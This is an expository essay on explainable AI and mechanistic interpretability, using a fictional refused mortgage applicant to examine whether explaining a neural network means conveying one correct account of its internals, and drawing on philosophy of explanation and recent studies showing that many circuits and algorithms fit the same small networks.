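# Explanation of AI Systems: The Information-Transfer View and Its Alternatives

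## What is explained, to whom, and by what methods

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems comprehensible to people. Such work predates the name. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) recounts that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a substantial component for explaining its advice, and that by the 1990s researchers were studying how to understand neural networks. Researchers in the neighbouring field of interpretability study what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Both fields have become more urgent now that neural networks are used in decisions about credit, hiring and medical treatment. The rules that such a network follows emerge from training rather than being written by a person, so it is not obvious what would count as an explanation of one of its decisions.

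### Lucie's mortgage application

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the difficulty in *Making AI Intelligible* with the fictional case of Lucie, who needs a mortgage. She fills in a form on her bank's website, hands over the passwords to her social media accounts, and is refused within minutes. Her credit score is 550 on a scale from 1 to 1,000, which is very poor. No human took part directly in the decision. A neural network called SmartCredit computed the score, and another part of the system turned her down because of it.

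Lucie first asks what the number means. The bank tells her it is a credit score, which represents how credit-worthy she is. She then asks what makes the number an assessment of her credit-worthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 small calculating units ("neurons") and a weight on each of the about 150,000 connections between them. Lucie cannot see what the diagram has to do with her loan.

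So the bank then describes the training history. The programmers started with millions of old credit cases, each containing a person's records and the score a human assessor had given. The program repeatedly computed a score for an old case, compared it with the assessor's, and adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. The bank adds that with other training data, the same starting network might have learned to predict people's favourite films. This has some bearing on Lucie's second question, but she finds it too abstract to help. She wants to know why she in particular got 550.

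The bank then lets Lucie watch the whole computation. Her case enters as a list of about 100,000 integers, one of which is her number of Twitter followers, and the network's layers turn them into a score of 550. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that figure has to do with her credit-worthiness. This is her third question, which asks how the score results from other meaningful considerations. The bank replies that the figure means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole yields an assessment. She then asks whether the reason was her low income, the late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where each item appears in the input, but then it can only point again to the millions of operations that follow.

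The case is useful because the bank is unusually forthcoming, so secrecy cannot be the reason Lucie lacks answers. Cappelen and Dever use her questions to motivate a theory of what the outputs of AI systems mean. They also say why the answers matter. Lucie would like to know what to change before she applies again, and a reason would help her see that the refusal was not arbitrary. The bank will find it harder to work out when and why SmartCredit makes mistakes if it cannot tell why the system scores people as it does.

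### The thing explained and the person it is for

Part of the trouble is that Lucie and the bank keep talking about different things. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines terms that help describe this problem. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, the explainer is whoever gives the explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it. The paper defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to the explainee's understanding of the explanandum, in some context and for some goal. By that definition, the diagram may well be an explanation for one of the bank's engineers but not for Lucie.

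The conversation goes wrong because the explanandum changes, although the explainee stays the same throughout. The diagram and the training history concern how SmartCredit is built and how it came to score applicants in general. Only the computation that Lucie watches concerns her own score of 550. Researchers call an account of one output a local explanation and an account of the model's general behaviour a global one, and the two can differ. For example, SmartCredit might rely heavily on income across all applicants, even if income had little to do with Lucie's result because hers was close to average.

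People considering a loan refusal tend to want a local explanation, one that covers the single decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, researchers showed experts a refused application with several explanations of it. The experts preferred the local explanations, which they found clearer and more intuitive, and judged the global ones uninformative. Their answers did not appear to depend on whether the system had correctly classed the applicant as high-risk.

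People discussing a single case can still confuse two questions. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit", which is about SmartCredit, from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about Lucie. A network can predict defaults accurately from facts that merely accompany financial trouble, so even an excellent answer to the first question might not answer the second. If following French film fans did lower Lucie's score, unfollowing them would presumably not make her better able to repay a loan.

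Lucie is also only one possible explainee. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes people by what they want an explanation for. People affected by a decision, like Lucie, want to get a better result or contest the one they have. Users, such as a loan officer who sees the score before deciding, want to know how far to trust it. Developers want to find and fix faults. The list should also include auditors and regulators, who check whether the bank complies with the law. According to Martens and colleagues, they may demand rigorous documentation that would be of little use to a customer.

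The boundaries between these groups are loose. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) counts consumers' and workers' organisations among the affected because they act for individuals. It also distinguishes operators who must approve every output before it takes effect from those who only monitor the system and can stop it. The groups also differ in which facts they want disclosed. If the bank tells Lucie that it would have approved her with a monthly income above 3,000 dollars, it gives her useful information but also reveals its threshold.

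### How a network computes an output

A neural network produces its output by repeating one simple operation a great many times. A neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that replaces any negative number with zero. Given the inputs 3 and 2, the weights 0.5 and 1, and a constant of zero, it puts out 3.5. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −0.5 and the neuron would put out zero. For a whole layer one can write

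$$h_k = \sigma(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the list of numbers from the layer before, $W_k$ the table of weights, $b_k$ the constants and $\sigma$ the fixed function. In Lucie's case $h_0$ is her list of 100,000 integers, and the last layer delivers the 550.

After training, the weights are the same for every applicant. The numbers that the neurons output, which researchers call activations, differ from one applicant to the next. The 13,483 that Lucie noticed is an activation. A model's internals are its weights, its activations and the computations that link them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more elaborate layers and far more weights, but they too turn their input into [long lists of numbers](#) before producing any words.

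All this is open to inspection, and the weights are in one sense a complete account of the model, since anyone who has them can recompute Lucie's score exactly. But beyond the first layer, they contain no mention of income or late payments. The programmers never decided what the neuron behind the 13,483 should stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) concludes that the opacity is not only due to limited access, because even the designers, who can observe every step of training, may not understand how the network learns.

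One obstacle to labeling neurons one at a time is that a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model reacted both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers have recently begun to disagree about how serious this obstacle is. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable, even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also find neurons in language models easier to interpret than earlier work had assumed. But they interpret neurons by studying which passages make a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. Someone who has only the list of weights, as Lucie does, still has to do that work.

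### The main kinds of explanation

Most explanations therefore leave out nearly everything and try to keep what matters. Feature attribution, one of the most common methods, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, usually compared with a reference case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. In an invented example, a reference applicant scores 640 and Lucie scores 90 points less, a difference that might break down into −60 for late payments, −40 for income and +10 for a long-standing bank account. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture.

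A surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the first, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines global and local surrogates. A global surrogate has low complexity and approximates the original well on all the inputs for which people intend to use it. A local surrogate has to do this only for inputs $x$ within a chosen distance $r$ of a particular case $x^*$, so that $d(x, x^*) \le r$. For Lucie, a local surrogate would be a simple rule that gives roughly SmartCredit's scores for applicants much like her, and perhaps quite wrong scores for everyone else.

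A counterfactual explanation identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant who learns that the system would have accepted the application if their income had been 200 dollars higher and nothing else had been different. The applicant does not learn from this how the system weighs income or anything else.

Circuits come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections among them, that researchers identify as carrying out a particular behaviour. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, retell a well-known example of tracing such a computation. Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found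 that a pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared before the answer "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Here too the explanandum can be local or global. Some researchers trace how a model answers one query, while others look for the components behind a general ability, such as comparing numbers.

Stated reasons are what a language model writes about why it gave an answer. They include its chain of thought, the step-by-step working it writes before answering. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. It writes that the third side must be 13, adds the three lengths, and gives the perimeter as 30. A user can also ask for reasons after the answer has appeared, and *Not All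 Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) treats these later reasons and the chain of thought as separate types of explanation. SmartCredit outputs only a number, so Lucie could not have got either type from it. If the bank had used a language model to assess her, she might have received a fluent paragraph about her late payments along with the refusal.

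## The view that explaining a model conveys information about its inside

Researchers often describe heatmaps, circuits and written chains of thought as ways to show a person what went on inside the model. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions from 100 articles reporting user studies. In one, explainable AI is the study of how to capture the way an AI system decides, and of "interpreting and reporting it to a human audience". In another, AI systems explain their "inner workings" to their users.

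Few authors state this view so openly. Zhang and colleagues counted keywords in definitions of explainable AI and found "inner workings" 3 times, "reveal" twice, and "understand" 15 times. Researchers measured accuracy or fidelity, roughly how well an explanation mirrors the model, 14 times, more often than any other inherent quality of explanations. But they measured usefulness to the person just as often.

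The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) comes closer to the view. It calls a model interpretable if people can understand from its internal architecture or working principle how it makes predictions, but it also applies the term to a model that only highlights some link between inputs and outputs.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) reject the view. They argue that many methods rest on an unstated assumption that people will understand a model once they see the right internal structure. Opponents are often the ones who spell this assumption out, so testing it fairly requires stating it exactly first.

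### The five premises

The information-transfer view is the view that explaining a model consists in conveying accurate information about its internals to a person, who thereby understands it. It has five premises:

- Location: what explains a model's output lies in the model's internals.
- Uniqueness: there is exactly one correct account of how the internals produced that output.
- Accuracy: an explanation is better the more closely it matches the correct account.
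- Transfer: anyone who receives an accurate account understands the output.
- Use: people who understand an output in this way make better decisions.

Accuracy depends on uniqueness. If two incompatible accounts were equally correct, an explanation could move closer to one and further from the other, and nobody could say whether it had improved. Location does not depend on the other claims. Someone might think the answer to Lucie's question is somewhere in SmartCredit's weights but that no human will ever understand it.

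Lucie's case looks like a counterexample to the transfer view. The bank showed her every operation that led to her score of 550, and she still did not understand it. A defender can reply that a list of millions of multiplications is the wrong kind of account, and that a short one in terms of late payments and income would have helped her understand. This reply is reasonable, but the short account is less exact than the list, so exactness cannot be all that makes an explanation good. The defender therefore needs some standard for deciding which details to leave out.

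### Lewis on explaining an event

The idea that to explain is to inform has a classic philosophical source in David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986), which argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". An event's causal history contains everything the event depended on, directly or through a chain of other events. In Lewis's example of a car crash, the history includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car. It also includes whatever made the driver reckless as a child, and even the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could recite all of this, so an explainer picks out a part. Which part is worth picking depends on what the person asking wants to know, such as whom to blame or what to repair.

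Lewis counts many kinds of information as explanatory. An explainer can name a cause, trace a chain of causes, or say only what kind of process was at work. The information can also be negative. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a dignitary dropped dead, "just coincidence" is an explanation because it rules out a plot. By the same standard, the bank would explain something to Lucie by telling her that no employee had marked her down by hand.

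Lewis also distinguishes explanation as an act, which takes time and has an audience, from explanation as a body of information, which might never reach anyone. He is willing to call the largest true body of information about an event's causal history "the explanation" of the event. This is only a mild kind of uniqueness. There is one whole truth about the crash, but Lewis denies that there is one right way to divide it into separate causes, so two people who name different causes may both be right. The uniqueness premise needs the further claim that there is a privileged way to divide a network's computation into parts.

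Lewis does not quite treat explaining as a transfer of information either. He writes that the listener will possess the information if they understand and believe what they hear, so a speaker who tells the truth may still fail to convey it if the listener does not understand.

### Explanations that exist before anyone gives them

Accuracy has a different source. In the philosophy of science, Salmon distinguished modal, epistemic and ontic conceptions of explanation. On the modal conception, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, given the circumstances. On the epistemic conception, explanations are a matter of what people know and how they represent it. On the ontic conception, the explanation is a part of the world, such as the mechanism that produced the event. Salmon defended a causal and mechanical version of the ontic conception in *Scientific Explanation*, and held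 that explanations in this sense exist even if nobody discovers them.

Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, illustrates the difference with the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. One can say that Jon, a neuroscience professor, explains the action potential, or that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. But it would be absurd to say that Jon and the ions explain it, because Jon lectures about the pulse while the ions produce it. Similarly, an engineer at the bank might explain Lucie's score to her, but the path from her records through the network explains it in the ontic sense even if the engineer never describes that path.

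According to Craver, a lecture, diagram or equation conveys explanatory information only if it describes the ontic explanation correctly. A lecturer might tell his students that action potentials come from tiny black holes inside the cell. The students might follow him perfectly and repeat this in the exam, but they would not have a correct explanation. The accuracy premise requires a standard of correctness like this one, which does not depend on whether the audience is satisfied.

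Craver's lecture example also counts against the transfer view, because he imagines Jon giving an impeccably accurate lecture that leaves the students completely confused. Craver grants that the structures in question are often too complex to communicate directly, but he regards that as a separate matter, which arises only after one has settled what explains what. He also doesn't insist that the explanation must be a mechanism inside something, since his list of possible ontic structures includes laws, norms and reasons. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, whom Craver discusses, reject the ontic conception altogether. They hold that explaining is essentially a cognitive activity, and that people's representations of a mechanism, rather than the mechanism itself, are what explains.

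### Messages and inner representations

Neither Lewis nor Craver offers a theory of how information gets from one person to another. The information-transfer view tends to rely on the code model of communication, in which a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it. Claude Shannon formalized this model mathematically in 1948. In his theory, a transmitter turns a message into a signal, a channel carries the signal and perhaps adds noise, and a receiver reconstructs the message. Shannon designed the theory for engineers and deliberately left meaning out. By his standard, the bank communicated with Lucie flawlessly, because she could have copied down every number without a mistake.

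The linguist Michael Reddy argued in 1979 that English speakers think of ordinary conversation in much the same way. They talk of putting ideas into words and getting thoughts across, as though language were a pipe that carried thoughts. Reddy called this the conduit metaphor and thought it misleading, because it hides the work listeners do to build a meaning for themselves. Pafla and colleagues argue that explainable AI researchers make a similar mistake by treating meaning as private content that one party packs up and the other unpacks.

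Lewis writes that literal meaning and background work together in explaining, so it would be unfair to attribute the code model to him. One of his examples of an explanation is "we have lungs because they keep us alive", which informs listeners about the origin of lungs only if they already suppose that some process produces organs that sustain life.

The code model needs something for the sender to encode. For AI systems, this comes from a picture of thought in which a thinking thing contains representations of the world and thinks by performing operations on them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define a representation as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about things outside it, and so to bring about appropriate behaviour. They find that mechanistic interpretability researchers commonly rely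 on this picture when they explain a network by its "features". If this picture is right, SmartCredit's reasons for scoring Lucie as it did are already in the network, and the task is to find them and read them out.

Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a pattern of activations, from its content, such as late payments. The vehicle is inside the network, but late payments are not, and philosophers disagree about what makes a pattern represent one thing and not another. It might be the pattern's relation to the inputs, or its effects on behaviour. Anyone who reports that a pattern "stands for late payments" is therefore describing more than the internals.

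### Explanations already inside the network

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the most developed recent case for looking inside a model. It contrasts two attitudes to a neural network. One is to treat the network as an oracle and believe its predictions because it has been right before. The other, which the paper defends, is to suppose that the network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour that researchers can extract.

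Their argument starts from generalisation, the ability of a network to handle cases that were absent from its training data. A network can do this only if the data contain regularities and it has picked some of them up. They use "regularity" to mean anything that makes a shorter description possible. For instance, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce every position of an ideal pendulum, so the positions don't need to be stored. A network that generalises has formed internal structure that captures such regularities. Its "ur-explanation" (the German prefix "ur-" means "original") is the idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of that structure, and consists of computations over representations.

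Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their criteria for representation from Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Suppose researchers thought they had found SmartCredit's pattern for late payments. The pattern should appear when an applicant's record contains late payments. Removing it should make the scores less accurate. And if the researchers copied it into the computation for someone who had always paid on time, the network should treat that person as a late payer. The experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento" used this last test.

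An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. To make this exact, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation $E$ as an algorithm that runs in steps. Let $s_i$ be the values that $E$ gives for layer $i$, and $x_i$ the model's own activations there. Then $E$ is faithful over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that

$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and every input in } D.$$

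This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. A much simpler SmartCredit might start Lucie at 640, subtract 60 for late payments to reach 580, and then subtract 30 for everything else to reach 550. An explanation that subtracted the 30 first would also end at 550, so it would be behaviourally faithful. But it would give 610 as the intermediate score instead of 580, and so misdescribe how the model reached 550.

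Under this definition, no explanation could be more faithful than a complete copy of the network, because the copy matches the network's activations perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a computation, which is what the bank showed Lucie, the "straightforward explanation". They note that it is always available but typically neither concise nor illuminating, so they want explanations to be compressed as well as faithful.

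They go on to define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions on the explanations it seeks:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself and not the larger system around it, with its prompts, tools and methods for choosing words. Someone who explains an answer by reading the chain of thought is studying the system.
- Ontic: the explanation refers only to real entities. A person who says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether set things moving has told a causal story, but one with a fictitious cause.
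- Causal-mechanistic: the explanation traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. A correlation between ice cream sales and shark attacks would not qualify.
- Falsifiable: the explanation yields predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Proponents of this view do not claim that other kinds of explanation are worthless. Reading a model's chain of thought, for example, may well be useful in practice, but they would not call it a mechanistic explanation.

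Researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the ur-explanation, because nobody has a copy of the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore borrow the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, which says that the success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it. They apply this argument first to networks, which predict new cases so well that they have probably captured some of the real structure of the world. They then apply it to explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it names behave as expected when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.

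Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that ur-explanations are well-defined and unique. Their argument supports the first conclusion better than the second. An explanation's success is a reason to think it is roughly right, but two explanations that divide up a computation differently might both succeed. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the sequel to their paper, they report that two seemingly valid explanations of the same model contradict each other.

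An explanation must also be one that people can understand, but a network might use concepts that humans lack. These are the concepts in $C_M \setminus C_H$, where $C_M$ is the machine's set of concepts and $C_H$ is the human set. People could learn some of them with effort or a good translation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that people could never learn "alien concepts", and they believe that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts play a small part in what networks do.

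They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence is human-understandable, provided that the intelligence contains implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, this is true of most of the intelligence's important behaviour. They leave the definition of the complexity class to future work and offer no argument that the principle is true. They write that researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves even the weak form.

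In this defence, the hope of human understanding rests on an open conjecture, which is also much weaker than transfer. If the conjecture is true, each important thing a network does has some explanation that a person could follow, given enough time and suitable memory aids, but Lucie might still hear a correct explanation of her score and not understand it.

### Two claims that come apart

The information-transfer view claims that explanation conveys information and that this information is about the model's inside. Lewis's definition lets one accept the first claim without the second. In Lucie's case, the event to be explained is that SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Its causal history includes the model's weights, but also the old credit cases in the training data and the judgements of the assessors who had scored them. If those assessors were harsh on people with late payments, telling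 Lucie so would give her information about why she got 550 without describing any neurons.

The assessors affected Lucie's score only through the weights, so anyone who knows the weights and her record can predict the score without knowing about the assessors. Someone who believes in location might raise this as an objection, but the assessors are still relevant to explaining the score. The weights may show that late payments count heavily without showing why they came to count so heavily, and an auditor who suspects that the bank copied an old prejudice needs to know why. Also, the most ordinary explanation, "because of your late payments", names something in Lucie's record, not in the network.

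Researchers already produce this kind of outside information. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that removes one case from the training data, retrains the network, and checks how its performance has changed, which shows how much the case mattered. A counterfactual about an applicant's income is also outside information.

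One can also hold that an explanation concerns the inside of a model without holding that it must convey information. On the ontic conception, the mechanism in the network explains Lucie's score even if nobody ever describes it. Others reject both requirements. Pafla and colleagues, for example, call a system explainable insofar as people can use what it offers to check, coordinate and repair what is going on.

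Different evidence counts against transfer and location. If people in an experiment learn nothing from accurate descriptions of a network, that counts against transfer, but the cause of the output might still lie in the weights. If someone finds a good explanation without looking inside the model, that counts against location, but the explanation could still be information that one person gives another.

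### What common methods assume

Mattioli and colleagues read the papers that introduced well-known explainable AI methods to check whether the inventors justified them in similar ways. One would expect this if most methods were based on the same idea of what an explanation is. The researchers asked whether the inventors assumed that explanations exist independently of us, and how far the inventors thought people could come to know these explanations. They then sorted the methods into four groups, which they call paradigms.

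"Logical positivists" assume that an output has an explanation and that people can know it completely. "Contemporary realists" also assume that the explanation exists, but think people can study it only from some standpoint or for some purpose. The "interpretive" group holds that explanations exist only in human minds and that a good one fits human expectations. The "postmodern" group holds that a single case has no explanation on its own and can only be compared with other cases.

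The most striking result concerns four methods that make heatmaps. All of them use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input number changed slightly, and all of them compute these by working backwards through the network. Yet Mattioli and colleagues put each method in a different group:

| Method | How its inventors understood or justified the explanation | Group |
|---|---|---|
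| Gradients | It exists, and the rules of calculus deliver it | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | It exists, and a good heatmap picks out where the object is | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | It is, by definition, a set of scores that add up to roughly the output; the evidence is mostly visual | Interpretive |
| Integrated Gradients | It exists only relative to a reference input | Postmodern |

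Lucie's score of 550 illustrates the last row. The method would search for what put her 90 points below an applicant who scored 640, or for what put her 50 points above one who scored 500, depending on which applicant she was compared with. It would be hard to call either result the one correct explanation of her score.

Mattioli and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the labels are not always clear and that later researchers may have justified a method differently from its inventors. For example, an engineer could use Integrated Gradients while believing that the network contains one true explanation, and might regard the reference input as a mere convenience. The classification is therefore best taken as a record of how inventors defended their methods. Even so, it counts against the idea that the whole field shares the information-transfer view, because all four methods draw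 on the internals but only some of their inventors seem to have thought there was a single explanation to find there.

### Who holds less than the full view

Hardly anyone defends all five premises together, but uniqueness has supporters in mechanistic interpretability. Williams and colleagues quote a review by Bereska and Gavves, which describes much of the field as a search for "the true, disentangled features", and another paper that aims to carve networks "at their joints". Williams and colleagues see no reason to expect a single correct way of dividing up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the level that matters most depends on what they want to find out. Williams and colleagues would judge a division of a network by how well it helps researchers understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. They note that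 some interpretability researchers already seem to think this way. These researchers give up uniqueness but still look for answers inside the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation may be unique, but that the best explanation to give someone depends on the concepts that person has and on what they want to do. Guaranteeing the safety of a critical system requires great precision, but a rougher account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. Past a certain point, a closer match to the model can make an explanation worse, because at the highest precision it would include a lot of noise along with whatever was worth knowing.

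Many researchers also have no particular opinion about people like Lucie. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and put mechanistic interpretability in the second group. A researcher who traces a circuit hopes that other researchers will understand it, but doesn't have to expect that a loan applicant will.

Those who do write for applicants and loan officers often accept explanations that only approximate the model. Mattioli and colleagues discuss the view of Mittelstadt and co-authors that most work in explainable AI produces simplified approximations of complex models, much as scientists build simplified models of nature. Mattioli and colleagues add that this is hard to avoid, because any description a human can understand will be only approximately correct.

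## Whether a model's inside holds one correct explanation

Calling a simple explanation approximately correct requires saying what it approximates. According to the uniqueness premise, it approximates the one correct account of how the internals produced the output. In statistics, a similar premise fails when a model is non-identifiable, meaning that the data and the modelling assumptions leave more than one possible value for at least one of its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks, where non-identifiability means that several different explanations satisfy the same test of correctness equally well.

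Two explanations can differ without conflicting. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if both explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An explanation of Lucie's score in terms of neurons would be compatible with one in terms of late payments, because the two simplify SmartCredit differently.

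### Two ways to compute "exactly one"

Suppose a small part of SmartCredit checks whether an application is consistent. Let A be 1 if Lucie's form says she has a job and 0 if it doesn't, and let B be 1 if her bank records show a salary and 0 if they don't. The network should flag the application if exactly one of A and B is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR).

At least two algorithms compute it. The overlap method checks whether at least one of A and B is 1 and whether both are, and raises the flag if at least one is but not both. The one-sided method checks for a job without a salary ("only A") and for a salary without a job ("only B"), and raises the flag if either is present.

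| A | B | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods give the same flag in every row, so nobody can tell from the flags which one the network uses. The difference might still matter to Lucie, because if the network uses the one-sided method, but not the overlap method, the bank can truthfully tell her that part of it detects jobs without salaries.

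Researchers can try to settle the question by intervening on the intermediate steps. They could run the network on an application with neither a job nor a salary, which raises no flag, and replace the activations for one step with those from an application that has both. If the network uses the overlap method, replacing "at least one" should raise the flag, because "at least one" is now true while "both" is still false. If it uses the one-sided method, replacing either step should change nothing, because "only A" and "only B" are false for each application.

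This works well if researchers know which neurons carry out which step. Usually they have to search for those neurons too, and they may find them for both methods.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They tested the two strategies researchers commonly follow.

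One strategy is to find a circuit and then work out what it does. For each candidate circuit $S$, they deleted the rest of the network and ran what was left on its own. They measured its error as

$$\text{error}(S) = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs on which } S \text{ and the full network agree}}{\text{all inputs tested}}$$

and kept only the circuits with an error of zero. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in a circuit as logic gates, such as "both" or "at least one", that fitted the neurons' activations.

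The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that behave like its steps. Here they used swaps like the one above, and accepted a match only if every swap changed the network's output exactly as it changed the algorithm's. Each stage of both strategies gave more than one answer:

- Circuits: 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own.
- Interpretations: each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, or 45,543 in total.
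- Algorithms: the researchers tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly.
- Locations: they found 159 perfect matches between these two algorithms and groups of neurons, with several for each algorithm.

They repeated the experiment with many networks and other logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save computing time.

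One objection is that these are toy networks with far more capacity than they need, and the results give it some support. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have less room for duplicate explanations. But they are also much larger, which has the opposite effect, and the experiment can't show which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers.

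A more serious worry is that the test only shows what a circuit can do alone. A circuit that computes XOR after researchers have deleted everything else may do something different when the other neurons are active. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. This would presumably rule out many of the 45,543 readings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a standard of this kind, causal abstraction, as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. Causal abstraction is also all or nothing, which makes it hard to apply to partial explanations, and most explanations of large networks are partial.

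Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation was not enough to single one out in their experiments either. They also doubt that anyone should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it contains one more neuron.

### Twelve neurons in a language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for different circuits that explain the same behavior. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) examines a common test in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name. It reports two circuits, or parts of the model, that each do this perfectly. Only 4.1% of their combined contents belonged to both.

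*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a demonstration from the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A language model correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. After researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba" instead, whereas removing 18 random neurons made little difference. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that no other neurons could have the same effect.

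Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three small models. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Answering it takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the simpler question of who the film's main character is. All three models then scored "Simba" above "Scar". Across 10 or 11 such questions per model, this replacement flipped most of the answers, while replacing 12 random neurons flipped none.

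Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. A few neurons were usually enough. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Yavuz also looked for pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common and that each flipped the answer:

| Model | Answers that the 12 neurons flipped | Answers that non-overlapping subsets each flipped |
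|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's initial scores for the two answers were close, and in 4 of the 13 where they were far apart. Yavuz chose the cutoff between close and far apart after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

The study is small. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, and Yavuz intervened only at the last position of the prompt. The results cover only the 12 neurons selected for each question, and other alternatives may exist elsewhere in the model. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the models' scores, without checking that the models would write the other answer.

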